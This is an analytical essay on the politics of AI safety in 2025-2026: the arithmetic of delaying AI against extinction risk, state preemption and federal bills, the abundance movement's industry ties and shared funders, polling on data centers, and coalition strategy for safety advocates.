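Some of this disagreement comes down to arithmetic. About 60 million people die each year, and 8.2 billion are alive. Suppose, purely for illustration, that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths. A year's delay then costs 6 million lives. Extinction would cost 8.2 billion, so the delay breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by

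6 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.0007, or about 0.07 percentage points.

That is roughly one chance in 1,400. The figure changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that balances one year's delay |
| --- | --- |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths, and only people alive now count | 0.07 percentage points |
| AI prevents every death | 0.7 percentage points |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths and gives each person 10 more years, while extinction takes 40 years from each | 0.02 percentage points |
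| AI prevents a tenth of deaths, and 100 billion future people also count | 0.006 percentage points |
| Delay does not reduce the risk | No cut to set against the 6 million lives |

The interests of future generations can outweigh everything else. One of Crawford's respondents quoted a 2003 passage in which Bostrom estimated that, for someone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Crawford asked whether a cut of 0.001 points would then justify a delay of 10,000 years. One respondent said yes in principle, but doubted that anyone could recognise such a small reduction in practice. Another pointed out that Bostrom doesn't rely entirely on that moral theory.

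Crawford leans towards a "person-affecting" view, which gives weight to what happens to people who exist anyway and little or none to people who might never be born. He suspected that this was why he favoured speed. The first row of the table suggests it can't be the whole reason. Even if future generations count for nothing, a year's delay is worth it for anyone who thinks it would cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Lifland's many years of delay could also be worth it. On these assumptions, a ten-year delay would lead to 60 million deaths, but cutting the risk by 10 percentage points would save an expected 820 million lives.

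The case for delay therefore depends most on whether delay reduces the risk at all. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a year's delay cuts the risk by one point, and otherwise it has no effect. The expected cut is 0.1 points, which is enough to justify the delay. Now add a 5 percent chance that delay raises the risk by one point, perhaps because a less careful country takes the lead. The expected cut falls to 0.05 points, which is too small to justify it. Nobody can measure these probabilities well enough to tell the two cases apart.

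Pethokoukis has limited evidence that delay could backfire. In *AI acceleration* he quotes an economics paper which argues that technology probably lowers existential risk in the long run, through inventions such as vaccines and because richer societies will pay more for safety. That is a reasonable case for growth over centuries, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to spread the next two years' worth of frontier AI research over four.

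A pause by one company may also delay very little. Lifland's group estimated that Anthropic's decision to start training its next model at least six weeks late would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. A slowdown at the frontier would not take existing models away from doctors and scientists, so it might cause fewer deaths than the illustration assumes. Dario Amodei expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still wants companies to improve their models more slowly, and says progress "will still seem fast".

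### Is AI a normal technology?

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Derek Thompson (2026) says he thinks most of the urgent disagreements about AI policy come from a disagreement about the technology itself. He starts from *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, in which the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool that spreads through society as earlier tools did. They reject the picture of it as a separate, superintelligent species. A "normal" technology in their sense can still be a major one, as electricity and the internet are.

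Thompson gives historical examples of what would then be unsurprising. Railways produced bubbles and monopolies. The combustion engine destroyed farm jobs, and other jobs replaced them. Meatpacking and coal mining were dangerous until regulation caught up. Locks improved along with lockpicks. In May 2026 he added that American unemployment was below 5 percent, and that employment and wages were rising for radiologists, whom many had expected AI to replace.

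Thompson admires the essay but asks what happens if it is wrong. The rival view is that automated AI R&D will set off recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better one. Thompson contrasts this with cars, which changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028 at 60 percent.

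If AI is a normal technology, the lessons of housing mostly apply. Society can fix problems as they appear, and a general slowdown would lead to deaths for little gain. If AI can rapidly improve itself, society might run out of time to fix them. Employment figures don't help much to settle which is right, because they measure how far employers have changed their practices, and the new danger might appear in a laboratory first. The July break-out happened before the models had spread anywhere. By September Amodei was writing that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer.

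Even the normal view doesn't justify leaving AI alone. Coal mines became safer only after legislators passed rules and inspectors enforced them, and many miners had died by then.

### Abundance writers who want caution

Pethokoukis is right that some abundance supporters worry about AI. Yglesias wants to prevent "a reckless sprint to recursive self-improvement", and wrote his September post partly to advise worried AI professionals on what to do and in what order. He was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a senior Anthropic employee who thought self-improving AI had a real chance of causing human extinction. Yglesias thinks the public had been discounting similar warnings because ordinary people assume that anyone who believed them would stop building the technology. Coxon's resignation made the concern easier to believe, but Yglesias isn't sure that everyone with safety concerns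 should quit.

Ezra Klein, Thompson's co-author, took the risk seriously well before *Abundance*. In his March 2023 New York Times column *This Changes Everything*, he wrote that humanity would have to either adapt faster or make a collective, enforceable decision to slow the technology down. His critics stress another side of him. The Revolving Door Project's *Don't Listen to Ezra Klein* (2025) reports a conference moderator's remark that Klein wrote his part of *Abundance* to bring progressives and Silicon Valley closer together, which someone could easily want while also taking the risk seriously.

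The Argument, a magazine that describes itself as abundance-liberal, reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* The reviewer held that the only question that matters is whether the book's central claim is correct, and at least treated extinction as a subject for argument rather than a symptom of panic.

### Preemption and the federal bills

The sharpest practical conflict is over who makes the rules. Chilson and Smith make a somewhat persuasive case for federal preemption of state AI laws. A company trains a model once and offers it in every state, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for the whole country, and a small developer has to hire lawyers to comply with every state's laws.

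Safety advocates object that the states have passed most of the existing rules. If Congress overrode California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act before passing anything comparable, developers would no longer have to make the disclosures those laws require. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court.

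Congress can preempt state law to different degrees. It can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. A safety advocate could accept a ceiling if the federal standard were high enough. A developer who mainly wants one set of rules should be able to accept that too, but one who wants fewer rules would not.

The strictest federal bill leaves little room for such a deal. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that British legislators have a bill with a similar aim. Congress had not passed the American bill by early December 2026, and the White House is unlikely to help. In *Roundup #88*, Smith (2026) puts the Trump administration first among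 the groups opposing a slowdown and says the administration opposes one because it fears for economic growth.

Some people who want strong regulation also oppose the ban. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he could accept a temporary pause, perhaps for several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) thinks a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far. Pethokoukis's charge may fit some supporters of a permanent ban, but it doesn't fit Marcus, who rejects the ban and still wants an agency.

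Amodei has proposed legislation to slow the development of advanced AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that safety experts think the legislation would still allow dangerous progress. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful AI first.

Members of both camps accept several of the same provisions. Between them, Crawford and the Institute for Progress back testing, monitoring, incident reports, whistleblower protection and a better-funded CAISI. Most safety advocates want all of these, even if they think they don't go far enough.

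The agreement doesn't extend to what should happen when a model fails its test. Neither Crawford nor Chilson wants an agency that must approve models before release. Many safety advocates see little point in a test if the company can release a model that fails it. A bill that requires testing but leaves the release decision to the developer could attract people from both camps, but its safety supporters would have to rely on publicity and the fear of lawsuits to stop a dangerous release.

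## Whether a pro-building message gains or costs AI safety support

AI safety advocates disagree about where to find votes for a bill that requires testing. Some would rather work with people who want to build more. A legislator who distrusts regulation might still back secure data centers, or a bigger budget for CAISI, if the person asking also wants more power plants. Similarly, Anton Leicht writes in *The Flood* that some potential donors welcome safety in principle but have qualms about the groups that now campaign for it. Leicht expects many employees of AI companies to become very rich when those companies go public, and to spend some of the money on AI policy.

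Others want to join the populists who are angry at AI companies. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that safety campaigners can't match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with large constituencies. A March 2026 protest against the AI race, outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. McCoy thinks protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers would draw far more. Leicht told the magazine that such a movement could end up dropping extinction risk, because the demands that rally a crowd don't necessarily make good policy. Transformer answers that the risk already comes last among the public's AI concerns, according to a 2025 poll by the group Seismic, so it may need a coalition to get any attention. That is a fair point, but coalitions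 also make compromises, and they can easily drop the demand that the fewest members care about.

A third group wants to stick to AI safety and work with anyone. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2035, and who tweets about zoning reform between television appearances. Even if she is right about zoning, people will start to wonder how real the asteroid is. The essay attributes part of the polarisation over climate change to activists who took up other causes, which persuaded wavering Republicans that climate policy was part of a package they disliked. It recommends that safety organisations take no institutional positions on other subjects and cultivate champions in both parties.

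One commenter replied that safety-minded people's aversion to the left had already done harm, because it led many to join the AI companies instead of opposing them. Another objected that much of the left thinks AI doesn't work, which makes it a strange ally for people who fear that AI will become too capable.

The single-issue rule makes sense for apartment construction but doesn't settle what to say about data centers. The essay counts compute governance as politics the movement can't avoid, and anyone who wants governments to track, secure or limit chips will eventually have to say where the chips should go.

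### Gyauch-Lewis and Demsas on the AI industry's ties

In early 2026 Dylan Gyauch-Lewis of the Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group, argued in The New Republic that abundance groups had grown too close to the AI industry and that this would hurt them politically. Two technology trade associations, Chamber of Progress and the New American Industrial Alliance, sponsored the Abundance 2025 conference. Chamber of Progress's members include OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, and the Alliance's include Meta and Palantir. The speakers included an Nvidia policy director and Dean Ball, whom Gyauch-Lewis credits with writing President Trump's AI Action Plan. John Arnold, whose foundation, Arnold Ventures, funds abundance work, joined Meta's board to advise on energy for data centers. Cheri Bustos, a former congresswoman who had registered as a lobbyist for OpenAI and Oracle, set up a group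 that backs the abundance movement.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the abundance agenda "a very convenient tool" for AI companies that want to justify using more energy.

These ties show that technology companies think the movement is worth funding. The money may not have changed anyone's position, though, since donors may pick people who already agree with them. Gyauch-Lewis partly concedes this by praising the skeptical articles about AI in The Argument, which takes Silicon Valley money.

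Jerusalem Demsas replied within the week in *Stop calling housing regulations "small-bore"*, published in The Argument, which she edits. She wrote that data center developers have little trouble building and don't need a movement to help them, and that the bills core abundance groups work on have nothing to do with data centers. Most of the column is about whether abundance advocates are sincere. She cited a study of Los Angeles County by the economists Evan Soltas and Jonathan Gruber, who found that already having permits raises the price of vacant land by 50 percent on average. Someone could reasonably devote a career to fixing the permitting process without caring about AI.

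*An Argument with The Argument* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) answered both points. Local opponents had already blocked or delayed data centers worth tens of billions of dollars. On the core groups, it pointed to Inclusive Abundance's interest in AI and to the infrastructure director of the Foundation for American Innovation, who told Congress that data centers should not have to go through environmental review. Gyauch-Lewis agrees with much of the movement's housing policy and believes many people sincerely support it, but thinks the housing purists are losing control of their coalition.

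Demsas's claim about easy construction no longer holds up well. The Lincoln Institute of Land Policy reports that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects, worth $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. A developer in such a dispute could well use a movement that opposes local vetoes. Her claim about legislation depends on which groups count as core. The Foundation for American Innovation published *Data Centers Are Not the Villain* (2026) about a month before the exchange. The Institute for Progress, which has plans for faster permits, seems an even clearer exception.

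None of this shows that Demsas is a front for anyone, but the sponsors' list gives a suspicious listener ample grounds to think so, and a safety advocate choosing allies has to consider that. Gyauch-Lewis suggests that abundance supporters stop giving conference slots to Nvidia and explain why blocking a data center differs from blocking apartments. A safety advocate could similarly praise new homes and transmission lines while staying out of the fight over data centers. That would avoid some of the suspicion, but it would give up the exchange of permits for security that makes the alliance useful to safety.

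### Who funds both movements

Gyauch-Lewis's largest figure is wrong. The New Republic says that Patrick Collison gave $60 million, half of a $120 million abundance fund. Berger and Reid (2025), in *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund*, say that the $60 million came from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Other funders, including Collison, promised a little over $60 million between them, but Berger and Reid don't say how much he gave.

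The correction matters because the fund's biggest known donor is a technology billionaire, as Gyauch-Lewis says, but one whose money also supports work on the dangers of AI. Good Ventures is the main backer of Open Philanthropy, which launched the fund and has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy listed "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" among its focus areas, alongside abundance. It also gave the Institute for Progress its founding support and helped Roots of Progress in its early days.

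Coefficient Giving says the fund works on housing, innovation policy, energy, clinical trials and state capacity, and on building the movements themselves. It doesn't mention data centers, which supports Demsas, at least for this fund.

The shared donor can also make pro-building groups' support less useful to safety advocates. If a pro-building think tank and a safety group both recommend a larger CAISI, a congressional aide may take it as agreement between two independent camps. An opponent can point out that one philanthropist helped fund both. The recommendation might still be right, but the agreement is weaker evidence for it.

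Safety advocates also cannot assume that they look more independent of the AI industry than their prospective allies. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists have grown too close to AI companies and that other people should take the lead. If Leicht is right about the coming donations, much of the money for AI safety will soon come from people who got rich by building AI.

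### What the polls measured

Gyauch-Lewis argues that Democratic voters care far more about corporate greed than about red tape, and that the public is turning against data centers. The poll figures come from Gyauch-Lewis's article, except Gallup's, which come from a later piece in The New Republic.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NBC, summer 2025 | Whether AI will make their family's future better or worse | 44% better, 42% worse |
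| Morning Consult, October and November 2025 | A ban on building data centers | 2 points behind in October, 5 points ahead in November |
| Politico, reported in early 2026 | Data centers in general | 37% support, 28% oppose, 28% neither |
| Heatmap, reported in early 2026 | Building a data center | 44% support, less than for gas plants or nuclear reactors |
| Gallup, May 2026 | New AI data centers in their own community | 71% oppose, including 48% strongly |

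Politico found 28 percent opposition and Gallup found 71 percent only months later, but the two polls asked different questions. Politico asked about data centers in general and let people choose neither side, while Gallup asked about people's own communities, where many projects are unwelcome. Even so, 71 percent is high. Opposition to nuclear power plants peaked at 63 percent in one of Gallup's long-running surveys.

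The Morning Consult polls are better evidence of a trend because they measured support for the same policy twice. The margin moved by 7 points, which would happen if only 3.5 percent of people switched sides. Sampling error could account for a good part of a change that small.

A poll about data centers is a poor measure of support for AI safety, because people can give the same answer for opposite reasons. A homeowner who opposes a data center for fear of higher electricity bills may not object to a company training the same model in another state. A researcher who fears that China will steal a model might support a new data center if it is secure, and Gallup would count that researcher with supporters who have no worries about AI. Somebody who ranks extinction last among their concerns may still want the government to test AI models.

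Public opinion of AI is clearly poor. Transformer reported an NBC News poll in which AI had a lower net favorability rating among voters than Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Sounding enthusiastic about data centers therefore probably hurts a safety advocate with a mass audience. The poll is much weaker evidence of how a dozen Senate staff members would react, since they may never have to defend a data center at a town meeting.

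A researcher could measure the effect of the message itself by showing voters one of three arguments at random: a plain case for AI safety, the same case plus a call for faster building, or the same case plus a call for a pause on data centers. Everyone would then answer the same question about a policy such as mandatory testing. Any difference in support beyond chance would come from the added material. Reliably detecting a difference of 4 percentage points would take roughly 2,500 people per argument, or 7,500 in all, and comparing Republicans with Democrats would take more.

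### Local opposition and the elections

Opposition to data centers comes from the right as well as the left. *The unlikely coalition behind the campaign against data centers* (Rosen, 2026) reported unease among rural residents of Republican states and some Republican politicians. The Foundation for American Innovation complains that the issue has united Senator Sanders with Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida. That should reassure advocates who worry that joining the opposition would mark AI safety as a left-wing cause. But in Politico's poll, Republicans supported data centers by 45 percent to 26 percent, while Democrats narrowly opposed them.

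Opposition to data centers has had some success in elections. In 2025 the Democrat John McAuliff unseated a Republican in a Virginia district that includes part of Loudoun County, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world. He had worked hard to link the incumbent to them. Democrats also won two seats on the Georgia commission that regulates utilities. But Democrats did well across Virginia that year, and the anger in Georgia was about energy prices. A candidate who promised cheaper electricity and never mentioned AI might have won the same votes.

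After the November 2026 midterms, the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy wrote that data centers had been on the ballot, and that the industry's lack of a "social license" in many communities was now impossible to ignore. This is good evidence that developers need local consent, but weaker evidence about support for AI safety, because a vote against a data center doesn't show what the voter thinks about how AI should be tested or paced.

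In early 2026, legislators in New York, Georgia and California were debating restrictions or moratoria on data centers. Weitzman (2026) reported in *The data center boom and backlash* that by September opposition had prompted states to pause new construction. A farmer worried about water and a campaigner worried about extinction can both support a statewide pause without agreeing about AI. But if developers then promise to recycle their water, the farmer may stop supporting it, and the campaigner will have lost an ally without getting any safety rule.

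Loudoun County has also paused data center approvals, even though, as Reason notes, data centers had cut residents' tax rates and funded their schools. This is discouraging for the Institute for Progress's plan to win communities over with similar benefits. But Loudoun may just have as many data centers as it wants, and a county with none might still accept them in return for the money.

### Hauser's challenge to safety advocates

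Jeff Hauser (2026), in *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, argues that people who think AI could kill everyone should be willing to sacrifice some of their other preferences, just as chemotherapy patients accept losing their hair and firefighters knock down part of a building to contain a fire. Hauser writes for the Revolving Door Project, which also published Gyauch-Lewis's rejoinder. The group has its own plans for the issue, having urged Democrats in an earlier piece to make AI skepticism an anchor for the party.

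Some people in AI safety see the stakes similarly. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little. Grace thinks badly designed rules will very often just slow AI down by accident, which is no great loss on this view. Grace also doubts that involving the public is very dangerous.

Hauser is right that someone who expects a catastrophe shouldn't reject an effective measure because of their opinions on zoning. But patients put up with chemotherapy because it attacks the tumour, and it isn't clear that blocking data centers would reduce AI risk. Apartments have to be near jobs, but a model can be trained hundreds of miles from its users, so a company refused by one county can try another county or another country. Andy Masley, who is very worried about advanced AI, thinks the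 backlash is unlikely to make AI safer by itself and is at best a chance to get more people thinking about AI.

The backlash could still slow construction if it continued on its present scale. At $130 billion a quarter, opponents would hold up $2.6 trillion worth of projects in five years. That is half of the $5.2 trillion that the industry's planned data centers would cost by 2030, according to a McKinsey estimate cited by the Revolving Door Project. The comparison overstates the opponents' effect, because it counts a month's delay the same as a permanent cancellation and ignores whether projects move elsewhere. But the sums are too large to dismiss, which suggests that the case against a slowdown has to depend mostly on projects relocating.

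When data centers are scarce, companies also still choose how to use the computing power they have. A company could cut its customers' usage to protect its research on automated AI R&D. Some AI doesn't need a data center to run. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026) points out that enthusiasts already shrink freely available models to run on their own computers, and that demand could shift towards smaller models.

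In the spring of 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a nationwide ban on data center construction until Congress passes further legislation, and presented the bill as a pause in AI development for the safety of humanity. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* nevertheless judged that the populist surge wasn't working out quite as traditional safety advocates had hoped. A national ban would stop projects from moving between states, but existing data centers would keep running and American companies could still build in the Gulf.

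### The Trahan-Obernolte bill

Leicht's main example shows what safety advocates can lose by allying with populists. In 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, presented a nearly 300-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have turned the most ambitious state laws on frontier AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and given CAISI more money and authority. In exchange, the industry would have gotten preemption of many state laws on AI development.

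Prominent safety groups rejected the draft. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that linked preemption to murders and school shootings and, by Leicht's account, left out what the draft would do for safety. Leicht attributes the groups' opposition partly to their earlier alliances. They had joined labour unions, child safety campaigners and right-wing populists to defeat the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, and most of those allies would never accept preemption in return for narrow rules on frontier AI.

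Leicht liked the draft, which probably colours his account. He also offers another explanation, that the groups believe public concern about AI is growing and they will get a better deal if they wait. If so, they might have opposed the draft even without populist allies. Leicht also thinks the draft was never likely to pass. He suspects the greater damage is to the next politician who cares about AI safety but disagrees with the coalition about something else, and who has now seen what happened to Trahan.

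Money doesn't easily overcome such problems. In the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, the safety-minded PAC network Public First supported Alex Bores, while Leading the Future, a pro-industry network, spent heavily against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher despite support that Leicht puts at $19 million. Lasher had been the presumptive nominee from the start, so the result is weak evidence about whether voters like AI safety. More worryingly, Leicht observes that the spending made the whole race about AI and that such fights encourage other candidates to avoid the subject.

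Leicht wants many separate safety organisations, so that a pro-technology moderate, a national security conservative and a left-wing populist can each hear the case from someone they trust. AI safety as a whole would then not need a single position on building. One group could favour faster permits and another could oppose them, as long as both asked Congress for the same testing law.

The plan seems workable for testing or for CAISI's budget, because neither depends on where data centers are built. It would be harder to sustain in a place like Loudoun County, where one safety group might ask officials to approve a secure data center while another helped neighbours try to stop it.
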